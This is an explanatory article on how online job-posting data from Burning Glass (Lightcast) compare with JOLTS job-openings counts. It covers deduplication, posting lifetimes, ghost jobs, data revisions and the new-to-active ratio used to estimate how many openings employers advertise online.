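# How well online job postings represent total labour demand: Burning Glass data and the JOLTS survey

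## What a job opening is and how JOLTS counts it

Employers and recruiters advertise jobs on company websites and job boards. Several firms collect these online postings in very large numbers, and economists use the resulting datasets to study which workers and skills employers want, including skills in artificial intelligence. Much of the US research uses data from Burning Glass Technologies, now called Lightcast. To find out how much of employers' total demand such a dataset covers, researchers need a count of job openings from another source. In the United States, they usually use the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many jobs they are trying to fill.

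A job opening, or vacancy, is an unfilled job for which an employer is recruiting, whereas a posting is a text on the web. The number of postings can differ from the number of openings because, as InContext's *What do job openings tell us about our economy?* explains, an employer with high turnover may advertise simply to collect résumés, one advertisement may stand for several openings, and some openings never appear online. News reports often treat the two counts as one. On 1 December 2026 the bureau announced that US employers had 7.7 million job openings at the end of October, but the Associated Press story that appeared as ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) gave this as the number of "job postings", which the bureau had not counted.

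### Filled jobs, openings and hires

In economics, total labour demand is all the work employers want done at the going wage, including both filled and vacant jobs. Openings are only the vacant jobs, while hires are the people who join a payroll over a given period.

The official openings rate puts the first two together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines it as

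openings rate = openings ÷ (employment + openings) × 100

so that the denominator is "all filled and unfilled jobs". For October 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reported preliminary figures of 7.739 million openings and 5.365 million hires. The openings rate was 4.6 per cent, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Dividing 7.739 million by 0.046 gives roughly 168 million jobs in all, about 160 million of them filled.

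A dataset of every opening in the country would therefore still cover less than a twentieth of total labour demand. It would also miss changes inside filled jobs. A firm that trains its accountants to work with AI has changed what it wants from its staff without having an opening. Burning Glass overlooks this distinction in an undated brief on representativeness, where it estimates its postings as a share of JOLTS openings and then describes the result as a share of "the total labor demand".

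Openings are a stock, counted at a single moment, while hires are a flow, counted over a period. If a shop with ten employees opens four jobs in March and fills three of them within the month, it has made three hires in March and has one opening on the last day. Its total labour demand that day is 14 jobs, 13 of them filled. If nobody suitable applies in April, the shop makes no hires that month but still has one opening on the last day.

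JOLTS doesn't count the three jobs that the shop filled quickly as openings, because none of them was open on the last day of the month. It counts the job that took longer to fill twice, once in March and once in April. Adding the two months together would count the same job as two openings, which is why the bureau publishes annual totals for hires but only annual averages for openings.

Suppose the shop advertised each job online once and took the advertisement down when it filled the job. A count of new postings, those that first appeared in the month, would be four in March and zero in April. A count of active postings, those live at any time in the month, would be four in March and one in April. JOLTS would record one opening in each month. All three counts are correct. The choice of count matters a good deal in real data. For Indiana in August 2018, InContext lists 45,896 new advertisements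 in the Burning Glass data and 119,123 in total.

The relation between stock and flow also varies by industry. The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). They are for July 2026, in thousands and seasonally adjusted, except for the last column, which is a ratio.

| Industry | Openings on the last business day | Hires during the month | Openings per hire |
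|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 326 | 366 | 0.9 |
| Accommodation and food services | 673 | 736 | 0.9 |
| Professional and business services | 1,138 | 900 | 1.3 |
| Health care and social assistance | 1,438 | 676 | 2.1 |
| Finance and insurance | 285 | 92 | 3.1 |
| All nonfarm industries | 7,271 | 5,054 | 1.4 |

Builders and restaurants hired more people during July than they had openings at the end of the month, while insurers and banks had three openings for every hire. This is probably partly because restaurants fill jobs faster than banks do. The definitions also contribute, because JOLTS counts a worker recalled after a layoff of more than seven days as a hire but does not count a position open only to recalled workers as an opening. A source that counts a flow will therefore give construction a different share of the total than a source that counts a stock, even if builders advertise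 every job.

### The sample and the question

JOLTS uses a random sample of about 21,000 establishments. An establishment is usually one physical location, such as a shop, factory or office, so a restaurant chain has many. The bureau draws the sample from a list it compiles mainly from state unemployment insurance records, which cover about 95 per cent of nonfarm payroll jobs. It adds railway establishments from a separate federal list.

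Before drawing, the bureau sorts the list into groups, or strata, by public or private ownership, region, industry and size. The design chapter of its methods handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, sets out how many establishments each stratum contributes:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ ÷ Σ NₕSₕ

Here n is the total sample size, Nₕ is the number of establishments in stratum h, and Sₕ measures how much those establishments differ, which the bureau approximates from their employment. A stratum gets more of the sample if it is large or if its establishments differ widely. Establishments with 5,000 or more employees are almost certain to be sampled, and they stay in the survey as long as they remain that large. Most other sampled establishments report for 36 months and then leave the survey for at least three years, with one panel replacing another each month.

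Interviewers enrol each establishment by telephone, collect its figures that way for several months and then move it to a web form where they can. The standard form, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Report*, takes an estimated ten minutes a month. It has space for six numbers: employment in the pay period that includes the 12th, openings on the last business day, and hires, quits, layoffs and other separations over the whole month. For openings, the instruction is to report all positions that are open and not filled on that last business day. A job is open only if it meets three conditions:

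- A specific position exists and there is work available for it. The position may be full-time or part-time, permanent, short-term or seasonal.
- Work could start within 30 days, whether or not the employer finds a suitable candidate in that time.
- The employer is actively recruiting from outside the location.

The bureau defines "actively recruiting" broadly. An employer can meet the definition by posting a notice online, putting a sign in the window, telling acquaintances, calling an employment agency or interviewing a candidate. JOLTS can therefore count an opening that was never posted online.

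The exclusions, by contrast, remove jobs that may well be advertised. The 30-day condition matters most when comparing the two sources. Suppose a school advertises in April for a teacher who will start in late August. The position is not an opening in April, May or June. If the school signs a candidate in May, the position never becomes one, because the bureau also excludes positions for which an employer has hired someone who has not yet started. The same applies to a bank that recruits graduates nine months ahead. A dataset of postings counts both jobs from the day they are advertised.

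Employers also leave out positions open only to internal transfer or promotion, and any they mean to fill through a temporary help agency, a leasing company or an outside contractor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* explains that agencies report on a separate form, so their workers are counted under the agency and not the place where they work. This can put a job in a different industry from the one where the work is done. The survey also excludes some kinds of work, including farm work, domestic service, the armed forces and unincorporated self-employment, according to the concepts chapter of the Bureau's handbook, so a web advertisement for a nanny or a fruit picker has no counterpart in JOLTS.

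### From 21,000 reports to a national figure

Each establishment in the sample represents many others, so the bureau multiplies its answer by a weight, which it corrects twice. The first correction accounts for employers who do not answer, who have become more common in recent years. Within each group of similar establishments, the bureau divides the weighted employment of all those that could have reported by the weighted employment of those that did. If respondents account for two thirds of the group's weighted employment, the bureau multiplies their weights by 1.5. The second correction makes the survey's employment match that of the Current Employment Statistics, the bureau's much larger monthly payroll survey.

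A hypothetical restaurant reports two openings and has a sampling weight of 50, a nonresponse factor of 1.5 and a payroll factor of 1.02. It adds 50 × 1.5 × 1.02 × 2 = 153 openings to the national total. The calculation assumes that employers who do not respond have about as many openings, relative to their size, as similar employers who do.

When an employer answers only part of the form, the bureau fills in the missing item using data from establishments with the same trend, whether expanding, stable or shrinking. It also cuts extreme values back to a set limit. New businesses take about a year to reach the sampling list, and many fail before then, so the bureau uses a model to estimate their hires. It then estimates their openings by applying the ratio of openings to hires among employers who reported.

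The last step is alignment. Hires minus separations should equal the change in employment, which the payroll survey measures with a far bigger sample, so the bureau adjusts JOLTS when the two differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) gives an example with small numbers in the 2020 version of the handbook's chapter on calculation. JOLTS has 40 hires and 60 separations, which implies that employment fell by 20, while the payroll survey shows a fall of 25. Hires make up 40 per cent of all movements on and off payrolls, so the bureau subtracts 40 per cent of the gap of 5 from hires, giving 38. It adds the rest to separations, giving 63, so that JOLTS also shows a fall of 25.

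Openings don't enter that calculation, but the bureau adjusts them too, to keep the ratio of openings to hires the same. In the example, the adjustment lowers hires from 40 to 38, so it also lowers openings from 11 to 11 ÷ 40 × 38 = 10.45.

The published level of openings depends not only on employers' answers but also on the payroll survey, first through the weights and then through alignment. Alignment is harder to justify for openings than for hires, because the payroll survey contains no information about unfilled jobs. The bureau in effect assumes that any error in hires affects openings in the same proportion. This is a reasonable convention, but nobody can check it against the payroll figures.

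The JOLTS count of openings also changes after publication. The first figure for each month is preliminary, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it a month later using late reports and updated seasonal factors. Each year it revises the previous five years of data. In the July 2026 release, the bureau lowered its June figure by 177,000, to 7.2 million, a revision about twice the size of the 89,000 rise it reported for July. The ratio of postings to JOLTS openings therefore depends slightly on when a researcher downloads the JOLTS data.

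Despite these limitations, JOLTS is a reasonable yardstick. It starts from a random sample and a written definition, it includes employers who recruit by word of mouth, and the bureau publishes standard errors for it. No one can calculate such errors for a collection of web advertisements, because it has no sampling design. But JOLTS is an estimate, so a gap of a few per cent between it and another series may come from error in either one.

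### Which breakdowns JOLTS gives

The bureau publishes national openings by industry, in about two dozen categories that run from mining to local government. It also publishes openings for four regions, every state and six sizes of establishment. Most of these breakdowns cannot be combined. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Presentation*, regional and state figures exist only for all nonfarm industries together, and figures by size only for the private sector as a whole. There is no figure for construction openings in Texas, for example. The only city figures are research estimates for the 18 largest metropolitan areas from February 2001 to December 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People are Asking*.

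In JOLTS, the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not collect the occupations of open jobs or the education, experience or skills they require, and reweighting the data cannot recover this information. The bureau began developing the survey in 1998 to assess what it called, in an older edition of its handbook, "the unmet demand for labor", and a count of openings at each establishment is enough for that purpose.

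JOLTS classifies openings by the employer's industry rather than by occupation, a distinction that is easy to overlook because an industry's name suggests a kind of worker. In October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, and Irwin took this as growth in white-collar professions that seem especially vulnerable to displacement by AI. That may be right, but the survey cannot confirm it, because an insurer's opening counts under finance and insurance whether the job is for an actuary, a programmer or a receptionist. Similarly, a hospital's opening for a machine-learning engineer counts under health care.

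For a question about AI skills, JOLTS can supply little more than a total, which is the main reason researchers turn to postings. An advertisement usually names the job and the place and often lists the skills, so one can count postings for data scientists in Ohio, or postings that mention a particular programming language. Researchers can use JOLTS to check the number of postings and their distribution across industries and states, but not their distribution across occupations and skills. InContext advises users to benchmark advertisements against a survey such as JOLTS where possible, and to avoid comparing occupations with one another, because advertisements do not represent all parts of the labour market equally well. Much of the research on AI demand does compare occupations in this way.

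The company behind the most widely used of these datasets started in 1999 and says its original aim was to develop technology for matching people with jobs. Under the name Burning Glass Technologies, it collected job advertisements from tens of thousands of websites and sold the data to governments, universities and employers. It merged with a competitor, Emsi, in 2021, and the combined firm renamed itself Lightcast in 2022. Older papers cite the data as Burning Glass or BGT, and newer ones as Lightcast.

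## How Burning Glass turns web advertisements into a count of postings

Lightcast merges copies of the same advertisement before counting, and each merged record is a posting. Suppose a hospital advertises for a data analyst on its careers page on 1 March, and a job board copies the advertisement two days later. The company's rules determine how many postings these two advertisements become, which months those postings count in and which occupation they count under.

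### Collecting advertisements and merging copies

The process starts with scraping, in which a program called a spider copies the job advertisements on a website into a database. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company programs a separate spider for each site and has collected advertisements from more than 220,000 current and historical sources, all public job boards or company websites. Spiders visit the fastest-changing sites most often. Advertisements on sites visited daily reach the published data within 36 hours, although Lightcast adds a small share up to 14 days late.

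*Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, a Georgetown University audit by Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), put the number of sites Burning Glass searched at about 15,000. By 2019 the number had grown to about 50,000, according to *Review of Burning Glass Job-ad Data* by Lancaster, Mahoney-Nair and Ratcliff (2019).

Deduplication, the merging of copies, has two steps. The spider skips advertisements it has already collected from the same website. Lightcast then compares fields such as job title, company and location across websites, and treats advertisements that match within 60 days as one posting. The hospital's advertisement and the job board's copy have the same title, employer and city, so they become a single posting that starts on 1 March. Lightcast removes up to 80 per cent of the advertisements it collects because they are copies. In 2014 the figure was "more than half".

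With so many copies, small errors in matching have large effects on the count. Out of 100 advertisements, 80 would be copies and 20 originals. If Lightcast missed one copy in twenty, four copies would remain and the count would be 24, which is 20 per cent too high. Lightcast argues that the high rate of duplication keeps the data stable, presumably because an advertisement it misses on one site usually appears on another.

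Little outside evidence exists on how many duplicates survive. Among 57 articles based on the data, Lancaster and colleagues found only one whose researchers had checked by hand. Those researchers looked at 40 advertisements for physician assistants and found three duplicates, two of them for a job that had stayed online for more than two months. The company treats an advertisement as new after 60 days, so these two were not matching errors.

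In Lightcast's example, Google first advertises for a marketing specialist on 1 March, and any advertisement for that job on another site in the next 60 days counts as a copy. The first advertisement after those 60 days counts as a new posting. If Google repeated the advertisement every day for a year on different sites, Lightcast would count six postings, in March, May, July, August, October and December. The same advertisements would count as 12 postings with a 30-day window and four with a 120-day window.

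No single window for merging duplicate advertisements suits every job, because a short one counts a hard-to-fill job repeatedly and a long one merges separate jobs, such as those of a restaurant that loses a cook every few weeks and advertises for the next one in the same words. Carnevale and colleagues report that Burning Glass chose 60 days based on industry research, and that 60 days was a widely cited average for the time it takes to fill a vacancy. Jobs that take much longer than that to fill are therefore likely to be counted more than once if the employer keeps reposting them. A hospital that places three identical advertisements for three nurses within the window may also end up with only one posting.

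### When a posting ends

A count of new postings depends only on when each posting starts, but a count of active postings also depends on when each one ends. To check whether an advertisement has ended, Lightcast revisits the page and looks for phrases such as "Page not found". If no such phrase appears, Lightcast treats the advertisement as expired based on its age, after at most 120 days. A posting made up of several advertisements ends when all of them have expired, also after at most 120 days.

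Suppose the hospital fills its job on 20 April and takes down its own page, but the job board leaves the copy up. The posting can then remain active until 29 June. JOLTS would count one opening, at the end of March. The postings data would show one new posting in March and one active posting in each month from March to June.

An earlier version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* limited a single advertisement to 60 days and a posting made up of several advertisements to 121 days. Under those limits, the job board's copy would have expired on 2 May, so the job would have counted as active in three months instead of four.

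Such changes can move the whole series. In an undated notice, *Expected Change in Active job postings*, Lightcast expected better detection of expired advertisements to lower active postings by about 15 per cent from 8 October, with no change in employers' demand. It advised customers who wanted a stable series to use new postings. That is sensible for following a trend, but anyone comparing new postings with JOLTS must first convert a flow into a stock.

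### Coding the employer, place, occupation and skills

Lightcast next turns the text of each posting into as many as 70 coded fields. To identify the employer, it removes terms such as "Inc." from the name and matches the rest to its own list of companies, usually assigning a branch to its parent. Each company has only one industry code, which Lightcast assigns to all of that company's postings. JOLTS samples individual establishments, so the two sources can put a job at a retailer's warehouse in different industries.

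Lightcast assigns each posting an occupation using hand-written rules, and uses a machine-learning model only when no rule matches. To identify skills, a model searches the text for known terms and uses the surrounding words to interpret them. For example, "AWS" may mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. The average posting yields 13 skills.

The 2014 audit remains the most detailed outside check of this coding. The researchers drew a stratified random sample of advertisements, read the full text of each and compared it with the coded fields. The software coded state, city, job title, broad occupational group and skills correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. It was right 76 per cent of the time for the broad industry and about 73 per cent for the detailed occupation. Only half of the advertisements had education requirements, and the software identified them correctly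 in 85 per cent of those.

These figures describe software that the company has since replaced. Lightcast reported in its *HWOL Changelog* in April 2024 that its old occupation coding was over 80 per cent accurate and its newer system close to 90 per cent. In a Workshift commentary, researchers who work with postings described testing four publicly available tools on 65,645 job titles with known occupation codes. The tools chose the right detailed code for between 30 and 49 per cent of the titles. The researchers did not test Lightcast's system, and the tools they tested used only the job title. They also noted that vendors do not publish their error rates, so outsiders cannot check Lightcast's 90 per cent figure.

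Errors are also much more common in some occupations than the average. In the physician assistant study, 23 per cent of the postings under that occupation were for something else, often because "PA" in the text meant Pennsylvania. Burning Glass corrected this, including in its past data. A researcher studying a small occupation should therefore read a sample of the postings before counting them.

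### Why one posting is not one opening

Even a perfectly coded posting may not represent exactly one job. Lightcast acknowledges in *What's the Difference Between Job Postings and Job Openings?* that "one posting rarely equals one job opportunity".

An employer may use one advertisement to fill several jobs. In an example from Carnevale and colleagues, a firm hires five sales representatives from one advertisement, which JOLTS would count as up to five openings and Burning Glass as one posting. Lightcast records the number of openings when it can extract one from the text, but its headline figures count postings. The 2014 audit called for research into how common advertisements for several openings are, and nobody can correct for them without it. They are probably most common in work with many identical jobs, such as sales, nursing and warehousing, so postings would understate demand there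 more than in specialised professions.

Location can make the count too low or too high. If an advertisement lists several cities, Lightcast keeps only the first. In its example, an advertisement for drivers in London, Logan and Mount Gilead, all in Ohio, becomes one posting in London, even if the employer wants a driver in each town. Lightcast merges two advertisements only if their locations match, among other fields, so a company that advertises one remote job separately in ten cities may produce ten postings.

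Recruitment agencies cause a similar problem. They often conceal the employer's name so that applicants cannot bypass them, and in 2014 a fifth of all advertisements named no employer. Lancaster and colleagues cite a later study of data from 2010 to 2016 in which more than a third named none. If the Columbus hospital also hires an agency that advertises the job under the agency's own name, the company fields differ and the job can be counted as two postings. Lightcast flags staffing companies so that users can exclude them, but this also removes jobs that only an agency advertised.

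### Advertisements with no job behind them

Some advertisements, which the press calls ghost jobs, correspond to no current opening. Carnevale and colleagues describe an employer that will need three software developers in a year and advertises now to see who is available. The Congressional Research Service's *“Ghost” Job Postings* (2025) adds that an employer's plans may change after it advertises, or that a job board may keep its copy of an advertisement after the employer has filled the job and deleted the original. Staffing agencies sometimes invent jobs to show clients whom they could recruit. Lightcast deletes about 1 per cent of each month's data as noise, including pyramid schemes and spam, but a ghost advertisement from a real employer is hard to distinguish from one for a current opening.

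The most useful recent estimate of ghost jobs comes from Greenhouse, a hiring platform with records of what employers do after people apply. Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake "Ghost Jobs"* (2026) reported that Greenhouse classified about 19 per cent of jobs advertised on job boards in the second quarter of 2026 as ghost jobs, meaning that they drew at least one application but led to no interview, test or other hiring activity. The measure's main strength is that it is based on employers' behaviour, but it doesn't separate employers who never meant to hire from those who paused a real search or chose an internal candidate.

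Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reached a similar figure of up to 21 per cent by a different method. Ng collected 269,347 English-language reviews of job interviews at about 1,200 companies from Glassdoor, used a large language model to label reviews that suggested a ghost job, and then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the full set. In one of Ng's examples, a candidate heard nothing for three months and then faced no questions about competence. This may have been a ghost job or a badly run search for a real employee.

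The two figures do not corroborate each other, although they are close. Greenhouse counted only advertisements that led to no interview, whereas Ng's data are accounts of interviews. Ng's percentage is also a share of reviews, and popular employers attract many reviews for each advertisement.

Other estimates are weaker. Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* analysed 176,268 listings from the job site Indeed in February 2026 and flagged any that had been online for 30 days or more, a rule that would also flag many genuine jobs that are hard to fill. Entrepreneur reported an estimate from a company that runs a careers website that 27.4 per cent of US listings on LinkedIn were ghost jobs. The Congressional Research Service points out that the firms behind such estimates sell hiring-related services and vary in how much they disclose about their methods.

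In *Arizona senator warns 'ghost jobs' are warping labor data*, Grigera Naón (2026) compared the 7.6 million openings of April 2026 with that month's 5.1 million hires and wrongly concluded that about one in three advertised positions led to no hire. Openings are counted at the end of the month and hires over the whole month, so the difference between them does not measure how many positions led to no hire. The same calculation would give construction a negative number of ghost jobs in July 2026, when builders' hires exceeded their openings. The article also cites a survey in which 40 per cent of employers admitted to advertising at least one job they did not intend to fill, but that is a share of employers, not of advertisements.

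Ng and the Congressional Research Service disagree about whether ghost jobs also inflate JOLTS. Ng argues that they do, because nobody can verify that a job could start within 30 days and an online advertisement is enough to count as active recruiting. But Ng leaves out the survey's other condition, that a specific position exists and has work available. The Congressional Research Service considers ghost jobs unlikely in JOLTS if employers answer honestly, and notes that employers have little reason to exaggerate in a confidential survey. The Service's argument is stronger, although an employer that advertises all year for a scarce specialist might reasonably report an opening or not.

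Ghost advertisements therefore raise the number of postings more than the number of JOLTS openings. If a fifth of postings were ghost advertisements, they would raise the coverage ratio (postings divided by JOLTS openings) by 25 per cent. The Greenhouse figure can't be used to correct the ratio, because nobody has measured the share of ghost advertisements in Lightcast's data. That share probably also varies by type of job. Ng found more signs of ghost jobs in specialised industries and larger firms, so the error may be greatest in the kinds of work that researchers most often use postings to study.

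### Why the count moves when the labour market does not

Burning Glass visited about 15,000 sites in 2014, but Carnevale and colleagues found that 501 of them had supplied 91 per cent of the advertisements since 2010, and the largest 1,000 nearly 95 per cent. Thousands of small sites therefore add little to the count, while gaining or losing one large job board can change it considerably. The count will also spike every two weeks if a spider collects from a large site at that interval. The audit recommended using a fixed set of the largest 500 or 1,000 sources to study trends, separate from the wider collection that job seekers need.

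The sources have continued to change. US postings rose from June 2025 partly because Lightcast resumed collecting from diversityjobs.com, a site it had dropped, according to its notice *Lightcast Postings (US)*. The company had also added specialist and state job boards and improved its scraping of Indeed and employers' recruitment systems. An economist unaware of these changes could have mistaken the rise for a recovery in hiring.

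Lightcast also revises past figures. Every four weeks it reclassifies all its raw advertisements, old and new, with its latest software, removes duplicates again and publishes the result. This keeps definitions consistent over time. For example, when Lightcast introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it also identified the skill in postings from earlier years. But two researchers who download data for the same month at different times can get different counts.

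Most of the documented US revisions are small. In November 2023 Lightcast began using better company names in deduplication, which allowed it to find more duplicate postings. The estimated change in new postings ranged from a rise of 0.7 per cent for 2020 to a fall of 1.2 per cent for the first nine months of 2023. Some single months changed more, with the April 2023 count rising by 1.3 per cent and the June count falling by 2.9 per cent. The new method alone therefore lowered June by about 4 per cent relative to April.

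A larger US revision followed on 16 January 2026. Lightcast's *Analyst Platform Changelog* records that the company started including postings not tied to any particular state and improved its assignment of postings to cities. It projected that national counts would rise by about 5 per cent for each month from January 2023 onward. By comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its June 2026 figure for openings by about 2.4 per cent. If Lightcast left the counts for 2022 unchanged, the revised series has an artificial step of about 5 per cent between December 2022 and January 2023, which could mislead anyone studying trends.

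Revisions outside the United States have been much larger. Lightcast's notice for the same date, *Lightcast Postings (Global): Volume & Skills Changes*, attributes them to new national sources and better geocoding. The table gives its estimates for selected countries. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the resulting change in 2025 postings relative to 2024.

| Country | Revision to 2024 | Revision to 2025 | Effect on 2025 relative to 2024 |
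|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | +30% | +30% | none |
| France | +7% | +11% | +4% |
| Germany | +15% | +20% | +4% |
| Belgium | +30% | +40% | +8% |
| Spain | +8% | +20% | +11% |

Lightcast tells customers that year-over-year trends remain consistent with earlier analyses. Its own estimates support this for the Netherlands but not for Spain, where growth in postings between 2024 and 2025 is now 11 per cent instead of zero. According to Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst*, a similar change a year earlier raised Austria's count by 63 per cent for 2021 and 28 per cent for 2024.

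Revisions also affect other organisations' figures. Help Wanted OnLine (HWOL), the Conference Board's series on US online job advertisements, now uses Lightcast's data. In June 2023 the Conference Board had to restate HWOL's counts of active jobs back to 2015 because Lightcast had made a coding error in its definition of an active job. HWOL's counts of unique jobs did not change.

Counts by occupation and skill can change while the total stays the same. In October 2026 Lightcast merged more than 1,000 skills with others and created a new category for artificial intelligence and machine learning. It says that the merger loses no information, since a posting with a discontinued skill now carries its replacement. But a researcher who repeats an older analysis may no longer find some of the original skills under the same names. A category will also pick up more postings as Lightcast adds skills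 to it, even if employers' advertisements do not change.

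## Converting new postings into active postings

Unlike JOLTS openings, a month's new postings in the Burning Glass data leave out jobs that employers advertised in earlier months and have not yet filled. They also include jobs that employers advertised and filled within the month, which JOLTS does not count.

These two differences have opposite effects, and how far they offset each other depends on how quickly employers fill jobs. For June 2013, the 1.6 million new postings in the Burning Glass data equal 41 per cent of the 3.9 million openings in JOLTS, but that is not the share of openings that employers advertised online.

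In its brief on representativeness, Burning Glass mentions only the first difference. It describes JOLTS as a count of active postings, which includes each posting in every month it stays up. The usual remedy is therefore to inflate the count of new postings to include those carried over from the month before.

### The ratio borrowed from Help Wanted OnLine

Carnevale and colleagues devised this remedy to convert Burning Glass's count of new postings into a count of active postings. HWOL published both counts. The Conference Board's technical notes (2015) define new advertisements as those that did not appear in the previous reference period, and total advertisements as all those that appeared during the period, whether new or reposted from the month before. Both counts exclude duplicates, so HWOL's total corresponds to active postings.

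The method divides new postings by r, the new-to-active ratio in HWOL:

active postings = new postings ÷ r

The Conference Board had put the share of new advertisements in HWOL's total at about 60 per cent, and Carnevale and colleagues assumed a similar share in the Burning Glass data. They divided the 1.6 million new postings for June 2013 by 0.6 to get about 2.7 million active postings, including those left over from May. This was 69 per cent of the 3.9 million openings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had announced for the last business day of June, and the researchers concluded that employers posted roughly 70 per cent of openings online. They treated June as a high month and gave 60 to 70 per cent as the general range. Burning Glass later used the same method to estimate a share of 85 per cent for 2016.

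The result depends heavily on r. If half of the active postings were new, the 1.6 million new postings would correspond to 3.2 million active postings, or 82 per cent of JOLTS openings. If 70 per cent were new, they would correspond to 2.3 million, or 59 per cent.

The ratio reflects how long advertisements stay up. Suppose an employer posts one advertisement at noon every day and takes each one down after 20 days, so that 20 are live at any midnight. A 30-day month then begins with 20 advertisements from the month before and adds 30 new ones. That makes 50 active advertisements, of which 60 per cent are new. More generally, if employers post N advertisements a month at a steady rate and each stays up for D months on average, then N × D are live at any moment, and

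active postings = N × (1 + D)

r = 1 ÷ (1 + D)

A ratio of 0.6 therefore implies that the average posting stays up for two thirds of a month, or about 20 days. A ratio of 0.5 implies a full month, and 0.7 implies 13 days. Using HWOL's ratio for other data assumes that postings there stay up as long, on average, as HWOL's.

### Whether the ratio fits Burning Glass

HWOL's data came from another company, Wanted Technologies, which collected from a different set of websites and had its own rules for removing duplicates. The Conference Board's *Online Labor Demand up 52,900 in June* (2013) reported 4.98 million total advertisements, nearly twice the 2.7 million active postings that Carnevale and colleagues estimated for Burning Glass in the same month. HWOL evidently included many advertisements that Burning Glass either never collected or merged with others, and nobody has shown that these stayed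 up for the same length of time as the rest.

Another difference is that HWOL counts an advertisement as new only in the month it first appears, whereas Burning Glass counts a reposted one as new again after 60 days. If an employer kept reposting a job from the start of January to the end of May, HWOL would count it as new once and include it in the monthly total five times, giving a ratio of new to total postings of 0.2. Burning Glass would count it as new in January, March and May, giving a ratio of 0.6. Dividing Burning Glass's three new postings by HWOL's 0.2 would give 15 active postings over the five months instead of five. The borrowed ratio therefore overstates the number of active postings for jobs that take a long time to fill.

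HWOL's own ratio also changed abruptly. The 2011 and 2012 figures below are from the Conference Board (2012), and the later ones are from its *Online Labor Demand Up 268,100 in February* (2014). Advertisements are in thousands and seasonally adjusted, and the last column is the first divided by the second.

| Month | New advertisements | Total advertisements | New-to-active ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
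| October 2011 | 2,771 | 4,266 | 0.65 |
| September 2012 | 3,013 | 4,813 | 0.63 |
| October 2012 | 2,942 | 4,736 | 0.62 |
| February 2013 | 2,488 | 5,072 | 0.49 |
| January 2014 | 2,395 | 4,918 | 0.49 |
| February 2014 | 2,698 | 5,186 | 0.52 |

The fall between October 2012 and February 2013 is much more likely to reflect a change of method than a real change. If it were real, the average time an advertisement stayed up would have risen from 19 days to 32 days within four months. The Conference Board's *Online Labor Demand up 106,900 in January* (2013) announced an annual revision for that March, with "several methodology improvements". The Conference Board also removed a large job board from the series in early 2014 and revised the earlier figures to match.

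The 60 per cent that Carnevale and colleagues used matches the older figures, but in the revised ones June 2013 falls between two months with a ratio of 0.49. With that ratio, the 1.6 million new postings become 3.3 million active ones, and the coverage ratio rises from roughly 70 per cent to 84 per cent. HWOL's revision can therefore change Burning Glass's estimated coverage by about 15 percentage points. The higher estimate isn't necessarily better, since the revised ratio may fit Burning Glass no better than the old one.

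Burning Glass data have sometimes given a much lower ratio. The Indiana counts that InContext listed for August 2018 imply a ratio of 0.39. Applying that ratio to the national figures for June 2013 would give 4.2 million active postings, more than all the openings in JOLTS. Data from one state in one month five years later are weak evidence about 2013, but they are a reason not to assume the ratio is always 0.6.

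### Whether one ratio fits every year and every job

Employers take longer to fill jobs when workers are scarce, so advertisements should stay up longer in a boom and r should fall. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) uses JOLTS to estimate how quickly US employers filled vacancies between 2001 and 2011. The average share of vacancies filled each working day ranged from 4.0 per cent in February 2001 to 6.9 per cent in July 2009, just after the recession ended. The average vacancy therefore lasted 25 working days in February 2001 and about 14 in July 2009.

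If advertisements stayed up exactly as long as vacancies stayed open, and a month had 26 working days, r would have been 0.51 in February 2001 and 0.64 in July 2009. Using a constant 0.6 would have made estimated active postings 15 per cent too low in February 2001 and 7 per cent too high in July 2009. Applying one ratio to a long series will therefore understate how much active postings rise and fall. HWOL's ratio fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62, in the year to October 2012 as the labour market recovered, which fits this pattern, although two months of data cannot establish it.

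The variation between kinds of work is larger. Davis and colleagues also estimated average vacancy durations by industry for 2001 to 2006. The table below converts these into ratios, again assuming that an advertisement lasts as long as the vacancy. The last two columns show how many postings would be active during a month, and how many would be live on its last day, for every 100 new ones.

| Industry | Average vacancy duration (working days) | Implied ratio | Active per 100 new | Live at month-end per 100 new |
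|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.3 | 0.76 | 132 | 32 |
| Retail trade | 13.7 | 0.65 | 153 | 53 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 14.6 | 0.64 | 156 | 56 |
| Professional and business services | 20.4 | 0.56 | 178 | 78 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 29.0 | 0.47 | 212 | 112 |
| Information | 32.0 | 0.45 | 223 | 123 |
| Health and education | 35.4 | 0.42 | 236 | 136 |
| All nonfarm industries | 20.0 | 0.57 | 177 | 77 |

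Applying a ratio of 0.6 to every industry gives 167 active postings per 100 new ones. That is fairly close to the average for all industries, but 26 per cent too high for construction and 29 per cent too low for health and education. The method can therefore give a reasonable national total while misstating the mix of jobs. It will understate any group of jobs whose advertisements stay up longer than average, which may include jobs for AI specialists.

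In HWOL, the share of advertisements that are new also varies by place. In February 2014 it was 43 per cent in South Dakota and 65 per cent in Hawaii. Among large metropolitan areas, it ranged from 44 per cent in Atlanta to 68 per cent in Honolulu.

The Conference Board sold separate series for new and total advertisements by broad occupation through the data distributor Haver Analytics, so a researcher could have used a different ratio for each occupational group. That would have accounted for differences between occupations, but not for the differences between the two companies.

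### Active postings and a one-day count

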